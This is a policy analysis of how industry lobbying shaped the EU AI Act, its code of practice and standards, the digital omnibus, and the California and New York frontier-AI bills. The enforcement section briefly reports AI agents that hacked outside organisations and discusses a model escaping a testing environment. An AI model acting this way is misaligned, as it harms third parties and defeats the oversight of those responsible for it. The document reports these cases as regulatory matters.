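The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and law enforcement, and left most of the rest alone. It had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added that later, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Large technology companies had already lobbied the Commission while it was drafting the proposal, but for the right to assess high-risk systems themselves, according to *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying and wants it greatly reduced.

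The AI Act regulates AI mainly by use, which makes it hard to apply to a model with thousands of uses. If an employer ranks job applicants with a chatbot, either the employer or the developer of the underlying model could be responsible for checking it for bias. Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever put a model to a high-risk use. In late 2022 the Council proposed that some high-risk requirements also apply to general-purpose systems, but it left the difficult details for the Commission to settle later.

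OpenAI joined the lobbying in 2022. Three of its staff met Commission officials in June, and in September it sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper, which TIME later obtained through freedom of information requests. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company argued GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. It asked legislators to scrap an amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

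The text the Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and contained an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME.

That is true, but the white paper may have had little influence. In March 2023, six months after OpenAI sent it, the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, were still proposing high-risk status for systems that write complex text without human oversight. The lobbying that followed may have mattered more. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that members of the Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI in March, more than in any other month that year, including four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By June the Parliament had dropped the proposal. Axel Voss, a conservative member, had also objected to it,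 arguing that it would label many harmless activities high-risk. His criticism was fair, because the rule would have treated a chatbot's recipes like its medical advice.

### What companies wanted from the trilogues

The Parliament created a category of "foundation models" instead of giving them high-risk status. It defined these as models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Their providers would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that their output came from AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. OpenAI supported the category, but Altman warned in May that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, and then withdrew the warning.

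Companies now had a specific text to lobby over. Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt foundation models that were not on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the copyright summary. Meta sent national governments a 134-page document that copied the negotiators' four-column layout, with "Meta's suggestion" in the column where the agreed text would go.

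In October negotiators considered a stricter top tier for "very capable" models, with outside vetting and independent auditors. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into it. Microsoft had already adapted to the plan in a position paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported it. The paper argued for regulating only the most capable models. Google asked negotiators to reject the top tier.

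### Mistral and the three governments

National governments posed the most serious threat to the rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that favoured codes of conduct for foundation models over binding duties. At a trilogue that month the three governments reportedly resisted any regulation of these models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out.

France had high hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up that launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital economy minister, was a co-founding adviser. He wrote that the Parliament's provisions amounted to a ban on European large language models, and he helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, against the provisions. He also sat on a French government committee on AI with Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch and representatives of Google and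 Meta. Germany had a similar interest in its own start-up, Aleph Alpha, which had just raised $500 million.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes the three governments' turnaround to intense lobbying by Big Tech, but it does not show that Google or Microsoft persuaded Paris or Berlin. The group found that American companies had made similar demands and that Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was among Mistral's investors.

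### The December deal and the compute threshold

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after a 36-hour session. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says that they severely weakened most of the binding obligations on general-purpose AI. Binding obligations did survive, and they appear in the consolidated text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

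Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give information about the model to the companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source and does not pose "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

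The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train the model. A common approximation for this number is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's largest open model in 2023 had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, or 8 percent of the threshold. Mistral's first model had only 7 billion parameters. Even with 5 trillion tokens, a generous guess, it would have used about 2 percent. Meta crossed the line in 2024 with a model of 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

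At the time of the deal, the Commission said that the threshold captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those two companies had been among the hardest lobbyists, and the threshold spared Mistral, which is roughly what a government with a national champion would want. Companies would probably have set a higher threshold themselves. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* cites a researcher at an EU think tank who described industry attempts to raise the threshold and widen the open-source exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model is not dangerous enough to be included.

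The main requests fared as follows.

| Request | Who made it | Did the final Act grant it? |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose systems | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Yes |
| Duties for the most capable models only | Google, Microsoft | Partly: the heaviest duties cover only models with systemic risk, but every provider has some |
| No compulsory role for independent experts | Microsoft | Yes: companies may do the testing internally |
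| An exemption for models not on the market | Microsoft | Largely: the definition excludes models in research and development before release |
| No disclosure about copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | No |
| Codes of conduct in place of binding duties | France, Germany, Italy | No, though a company can follow a code of practice to show that it complies |

### Who got the meetings

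Corporate Europe Observatory's best-known evidence is its count, in *Byte by byte*, of the meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023. Of the 97 meetings it counted, 84 were with companies and trade associations, including ten with Google. Twelve were with civil society groups and one was with academics or research institutes.

The Observatory did not explain how it compiled this count, but it did explain how it compiled a similar count for the Parliament. Parltrack, a transparency project, collected the meetings that members had registered by 12 October 2023. The Observatory selected those whose title or related field mentioned AI in any language, and used public information to classify the lobbyists. Industry had 185 of the year's 277 meetings, or two-thirds, up from 56 percent from 2019 to 2022.

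The imbalance is large enough that a few errors in classification would not matter. But the counts give a short call the same weight as an hour with a commissioner, and they group Google with small European start-ups. One would also expect more companies than campaign groups to seek meetings about a law that regulates companies. The biggest gap is that neither count includes meetings with national governments, which caused the crisis in November.

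### Capture or industrial policy

The first question of the capture test, what the public interest required, has no firm answer because there was no statute to measure the drafts against. The answer to the second depends on which earlier text the final Act is compared with. The Act was much further from what the companies wanted than the Commission's proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. It was closer to what they wanted than the high-risk plan of March 2023 or the independent audits discussed that October, though both appeared only in negotiating texts.

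The companies put their requests in writing, so there is no doubt about what they wanted. The strongest evidence that these requests changed the Act concerns independent checks. Companies objected to outside experts, negotiators were considering outside auditors in October, and the final Act lets companies do their own testing. Even here, the companies were not the only influence. The US government had suggested in August that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent, and the negotiators may have given up the audits to win over France, Germany and Italy.

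Those three governments had their own reasons. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, said at a meeting with French and Italian representatives that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. A government that believes this will resist costly rules whether or not Google asks it to, perhaps partly to help a local company compete with Google. That would be industrial policy, possibly bad industrial policy, and it would explain the November paper without capture by American companies.

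European companies could still have captured French policy. The government needed someone to tell it how much the rules would cost a start-up, and Mistral's adviser, Cédric O, was a former minister who sat on a government committee. If officials simply adopted his estimate, this would be information capture, possibly helped by the kind of personal ties that lead to cultural capture. French government papers from before Mistral launched in May 2023 would help show whether this happened. If officials already opposed rules for general-purpose models then, Mistral probably just gave them a good example. O's prediction about how the rules would affect Mistral is hard to check, because the company still makes models but the final Act is milder than the text he attacked.

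The final Act is poor evidence of strong capture. The three governments failed to replace binding duties with codes, and the companies lost on copyright. If the companies captured anything, it was the choice of who checks the models, which matters a great deal if a company's own tests are unreliable.

### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated the part on AI and sped up its passage so that it would take effect before the high-risk rules' start date of 2 August 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

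The new law postpones the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure it. The law narrows the definition of a safety component and simplifies the registration of systems that their providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. It also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

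Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with companies' lobbying positions. They concluded that Big Tech had shaped the rollback with help from the Trump administration and the European far right (excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). Companies had asked for simpler rules, but so had others, and the AI Accountability Lab notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, openly advocated deregulation in October 2025.

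The official explanation for the delay is plausible. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. The softer duty on staff training is more suspicious, because the recitals base it partly on "experience shared by stakeholders" and on the burden for smaller firms.

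Here, unlike in 2023, capture can be tested against a statute, and policy clearly moved away from that statute in industry's favour. But elected legislators made the change in public, and it did little for frontier AI companies in particular. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the proposed delay did not directly affect the enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The final law gave the Commission's AI Office wider authority over products that companies build on their own models. Industry associations called the result a missed opportunity, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the Act as overregulation and the changes as largely cosmetic.

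### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

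The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office moved from a very cooperative approach to expecting companies to have their documents ready. In October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

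Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. One difficulty is whether it covers a model that escapes from a testing environment, since the exclusion for research and development could protect the company if it has not released the model. Microsoft asked for a very similar exclusion in 2023, but legislators may well have written this one without Microsoft's influence, because product law usually begins to apply when a product goes on sale.

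In November campaigners, researchers and two members of the Parliament called for full enforcement in an open letter, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want it to verify what companies report about computation and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare. This dependence and the office's small staff both leave it open to information capture, but the small staff would itself be a sign of capture only if companies had lobbied to keep the office small. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

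### Publishing meetings and drafts

Most of what the public knows about this lobbying comes from freedom of information requests to the Commission and the Swedish government. Such requests cannot make members of the Parliament disclose what lobbyists told them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have petitioned for an end to secrecy in trilogues, and the European Ombudsman has asked the Parliament to consider publishing trilogue documents without waiting for requests.

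Publishing drafts and company submissions promptly would help. TIME published OpenAI's white paper nine months after the company sent it, and six days after the Parliament had voted. Microsoft was able to respond to the October plan before the press had reported it, so publishing drafts would mostly benefit people with worse connections. If drafts and submissions were both dated, it would also be much easier to tell whether a company's request came before or after a change.

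A register of Brussels meetings would still miss conversations between Mistral and the French government, unless national governments also registered their own meetings. Negotiators who had to publish every draft might bargain more by phone. Campaign groups would still need enough staff to answer a 134-page submission from Meta before the next trilogue.

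## Who wrote the EU code of practice and technical standards

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It doesn't list those risks, specify who should test for them or define how low a risk must be. It leaves a similar gap for high-risk AI systems, whose remaining risk need only be "acceptable". Somebody has to fill these gaps after the law has passed, which gives a company that lost the argument over the law another chance to influence the rules. For example, if the company can choose which risks to assess, the duty to assess them will constrain it very little.

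The EU delegated the writing of both the code and the standards. Thirteen outside experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers models such as those behind ChatGPT. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, are writing the technical standards for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

### The legal effect of each document

The Commission asks a standards body to write a harmonised standard, then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that does so gains a presumption of conformity, so the authorities treat it as meeting the legal duties the standard covers. For example, if they suspect that the company's hiring software is biased, they have to show what is wrong, whereas a company that used its own method would have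 to persuade them that the method was good enough.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it must therefore monitor the drafting in detail.

The code of practice has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The Act lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists, but it reserves the presumption of conformity for standards. The European Parliament's research service says the same, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) both describe the code as giving signatories that presumption. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any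 standards for general-purpose models, so the code is still the more important document for frontier AI companies.

### Drafting the code

In September 2024, the Commission appointed the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on assessing, reducing and governing systemic risk. Almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups contributed. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

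Developers had better access than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that the chairs held separate workshops for model providers, and that American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions through an online tool and vote on which ones the AI Office should answer. They could not speak or post comments during meetings, and sources said they never received the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Campaign groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that the Commission again gave privileged access to a few leading American companies in the last weeks before publication.

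Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but developers could answer a chair's doubts on the spot in small workshops, which gave them more influence than a vote on a list of questions. Still, under the Act, providers are invited to help draw up the code, while campaign groups have only a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Commission wasn't required to include civil society but did.

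The Commission also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model developers, and CEPS counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the Ombudsman, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Insiders said the contractors organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This could have allowed information capture, because a summary can leave out the best objection. But nobody has shown that the summaries were slanted. Comparing them with the original comments would be one way to check.

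### The list of risks

The November 2024 draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The December draft added a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration", but kept large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. Google and Microsoft then sent national governments papers that asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to be moved to the optional category.

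5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, objected that the March draft had reduced its coverage of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent to voluntary measures in an appendix. Eight current and former members of the Parliament also protested.

The campaigners got part of what they wanted. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to this list, but fundamental rights became one of five broad areas that companies must consider when they look for further systemic risks. The others are public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of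 practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but that model providers had also won concessions.

This is one of the better pieces of evidence for capture in the European case. Two companies asked for a specific change, and the next draft contained it. The matching papers show that the companies coordinated or copied from a common source, but not that the chairs acted on the request. The chairs also had a defensible legal reason for the change, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. But the same definition applied in November and December, when the chairs kept discrimination on the list, so something changed their minds between December and March. The cause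 may have been company pressure, advice from lawyers or comments from governments that had read the two papers. The chairs' working notes from those months would help show which it was.

### External evaluation

Legislators had left independent experts out of the Act's binding duties, as Microsoft wanted, but the chairs brought them back in the code. The code's first draft called for independent experts to assess a model's risks throughout its life, where appropriate. The March draft required an external assessment before release unless the model was sufficiently safe.

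The final code requires a company to have qualified outside evaluators test its model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. The evaluators' task is also narrower than in the March draft. They test the model, but the company decides whether its overall risk is acceptable.

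Meta, Google and Microsoft all argued that the code went beyond the Act. They were right about external evaluation, which the code requires and the Act does not. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules", but the requirement stayed in the code. If the companies had captured the chairs, the code would hardly have included an outside check that they had already kept out of the law. The exception for companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one is loose, though, because a company could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that nobody suitable had applied.

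Companies fought harder over copyright, according to a participant from a non-profit group. Early drafts would have required them to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. By March, the draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such data.

### Who signed

The code was voluntary, so the chairs were writing it for companies that could refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies, so the drafters wanted to give them enough to get their signatures. Material capture can work this way. The US mission to the EU added to the pressure in April by sending the Commission a letter opposing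 the code, Euronews (2025) reported.

When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed in full. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. DeepSeek was not on the list.

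Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the chairs did not concede everything, but it doesn't show that the threats failed, because Google had made a similar threat and then signed. The companies also had less bargaining power than it seemed, since a developer that didn't sign still had to obey the Act.

### The standards committee

CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. The Danish standards body runs the committee's secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. The committee does not publish its membership. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) used LinkedIn and other public sources to find 143 people who said they took part, or whose colleagues said they did.

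| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, and almost a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the members.

The Commission puts the number of experts at more than 200, so the sample is incomplete. If there were exactly 200, the true share from corporations and consultancies could be between 39 and 68 percent, depending on who the missing 57 were. Consultants may also be easier to find on LinkedIn because they have a reason to advertise there.

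The Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's membership. In January 2025 it told the Observatory that industry still made up the majority. In its 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire that a committee task group had launched in March 2025, which showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. Both this result and the Observatory's could be right. If "independents" include consultants, then by the Observatory's figures 62 percent of the members are outside the corporations. But many consultants work for those corporations and do not have to disclose their clients. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how consultants were classified.

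Experts join the standards process through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, usually after paying a membership fee. They write the text in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus. A finished draft goes out for public comment and then to a formal vote of the national bodies, each of which decides its position in a committee of its own members. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One expert recalled that people from seven countries who expressed very similar opinions all turned out to have the same line manager.

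Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. One is Ireland's, which co-hosted a full committee meeting with Microsoft at the company's Dublin office in February 2024. The head of a delegation has to present the position agreed at home, but can do so with more or less enthusiasm.

The fees are trivial for a large company. Staff time, travel and hotels cost more, and experts usually pay their own travel and hotel bills. One participant from a non-profit group needed nine months to get access to the documents. EU law guarantees a place for four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they cannot vote.

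### Do seats give control?

Evidence that companies had captured a standards committee would be a standard that protects people less than the Act requires because companies worked to weaken it. Their presence on the committee is not enough, since standards committees are supposed to include industry. A standard can be compared with the Act and the Commission's written request to see whether it falls short.

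The committee's best-documented dispute was over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, which a Microsoft employee had edited. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, large American companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as its quality management standard. The Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, so a company following it could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profit. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, and the committee agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary.

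Despite their numbers, the companies did not win that argument, probably because the Commission can refuse to list a standard. Seats are a poor measure of influence for other reasons too. A member of one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five do the writing. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms and has no vote, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Not all companies want lenient standards, either. DEKRA, a German inspection and certification company with two people on the committee, could expect more business from strict ones.

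Companies may have more influence over the text the committee starts from. More than a third of its planned standards closely resembled international ones, and corporate employees had edited six of the seven international standards whose editors the committee named. Large companies dominate the international work even more than the European work, and the four organisations with guaranteed places in Europe have no automatic right to attend international meetings. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that the Europeans can reject an international text, but only if somebody taking part notices the problem. The expert who sat on both committees said nobody had challenged the definition of risk at the international level.

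That dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some of the people the Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies wanted the delay. Late standards eventually helped companies, because legislators cited them when they postponed the high-risk rules in the digital omnibus. But the Commission did not propose linking those rules to the availability of standards until November 2025, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. Before then, a company that stalled risked having to obey the rules without a standard to rely on. The delay may also have a more ordinary explanation, since the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their structure, their scope and the level of detail in their requirements.

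By October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published only the quality management standard. Even a published standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission lists it. Because the other standards are unfinished, it is too early to say whether companies have weakened the set as a whole.

### Who has the knowledge

The Commission has responded to complaints about industry's role by saying that turning legal duties into technical specifications takes expertise that companies have. Companies will also be the main users of the standards. The Commission says that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

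This argument is good for technical questions, such as how to measure a system's accuracy or record its errors. It is much weaker for deciding how much bias to tolerate in a hiring system, because an engineer at Microsoft has no special authority on that question. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation accepts that leaving technical details to standards has some advantage, but she does not accept that private organisations should decide about fundamental rights. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties believes industry's more important success came earlier, when it convinced legislators that a social question was a technical one. However, the EU has left technical details to standards since 1985, so legislators may have been following habit.

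The code of practice shows that companies can supply knowledge without writing the text. Its chairs questioned developers in workshops and then wrote the code themselves. Most of the leading Western developers signed it, so it must have been at least minimally workable technically. Independent drafting did not remove the pressure, as the change to the list of risks suggests, but the chairs published successive drafts, so outsiders could see what had changed.

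### Paid seats, public specifications and disclosure

The EU already pays for some civil society seats. It gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, and the trade union confederation €366,000, for work on all kinds of standards. More money would help most in the working groups, where a few active people write the text and a well-prepared objection can block consensus. It would have less effect on the final vote, which the national bodies cast. Only 4 percent of the members of France's AI committee come from civil society, so grants for joining national committees might achieve more than another seat in Brussels.

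The Commission could also write the rules itself. If standards are late or do not adequately address fundamental rights, the Act allows it to adopt "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity. The rules would then be written by officials who answer to elected politicians and whose documents the public can request. But the Commission would need far more staff. It had seven observers on the committee in early 2026 and used about a dozen officials for its 2025 review. It would still have to ask companies for information, and lobbyists would turn their attention to it. In February 2026 it said it had no plans for common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. A credible threat to adopt them may be more useful than adopting them, since it gives the committee a reason to write standards the Commission can accept.

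Disclosing the employers and clients of standards committee members would be cheaper than either measure. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry that Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint had started. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Commission had argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. That may be a reason to withhold drafts, but a list of members' employers and clients would not reveal any of the standards bodies' text. The French, British and Dutch standards bodies already publish who sits on their AI committees.

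## How state AI safety bills changed in California and New York

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress had not (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to hire outside auditors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

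### The two California bills

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to determine before training whether they could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers that could rule it out had to certify that under penalty of perjury, while the others had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and follow guidance from a new state office. The version that both houses passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), replaced the certification with a duty of reasonable care.

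| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or of similar ability | More than 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Liability for harm | Damages, if the attorney general sues | Damages, including punitive ones, if the attorney general sues | No new liability |
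| Power to act before harm | Fines for any violation; court orders only for an imminent threat | Court orders for any violation; fines only for an imminent threat | Fines for breaking disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
| Outside audits | Optional | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
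| Maximum fine | 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% | 10% of the cost of computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| New agency | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models | None; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |

SB 1047 became milder in some ways and tougher in others as it went through the legislature. The cost threshold excluded cheaper models, and companies would no longer be fined unless a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. But the bill gained compulsory audits late in the process, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed for 2028 and the final text brought forward to 2026. The new board also had some protection against capture because, although one of its nine members would come from the AI industry, none could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated.

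SB 53's fines are much smaller than SB 1047's would have been. For a model that cost $1 billion in computation, the maximum fine under SB 1047 would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a second, compared with $1 million for either under SB 53. But California can fine a company under SB 53 for ignoring its own safety framework even if nobody has been hurt or put in danger, which SB 1047 as passed would not have allowed.

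### Who wanted what from SB 1047

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In an early analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed labour organisations and some technology companies as supporters, and the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations as opponents.

The largest developers were mostly hostile to the bill. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had written to Wiener with concerns, and that Meta thought the bill could make California an unfavourable place to develop AI. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and asked Newsom to veto the bill. Andreessen Horowitz argued that it would affect start-ups and favour closed models over open ones.

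In July 2024, Anthropic told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted the state to hold companies responsible when a catastrophe happened instead of prescribing what went into their safety plans. Under its proposal, if a developer's plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused its model.

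The main requests can be compared with both bills.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce little more than honesty and the company's own plan | Partly: narrower fines, but broad court orders | Yes |
| No Frontier Model Division | Yes, but other bodies took over some of its powers | Yes |
| 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No | Yes |
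| No whistleblower rules for contractors | No | Yes |
| No duty on cloud providers to identify large customers | No | Yes |
| After a catastrophe, count the quality of the safety plan in judging liability | Yes | No |

In August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic (2024) now believed that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but was not certain. Amodei also disagreed with OpenAI about relying on federal legislation, because he doubted that Congress would act in time.

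SB 53 later adopted the five requests in the table that lightened companies' duties, but not the sixth, which would have made companies answer for catastrophes. This doesn't show that Anthropic's requests caused the changes, since other companies also wanted lighter rules. The omission of the sixth fits the position of the companies that opposed SB 1047 better than Anthropic's stated position. In his August letter, Amodei had warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 goes slightly further by requiring companies to follow the practices they publish, but they still decide what to promise.

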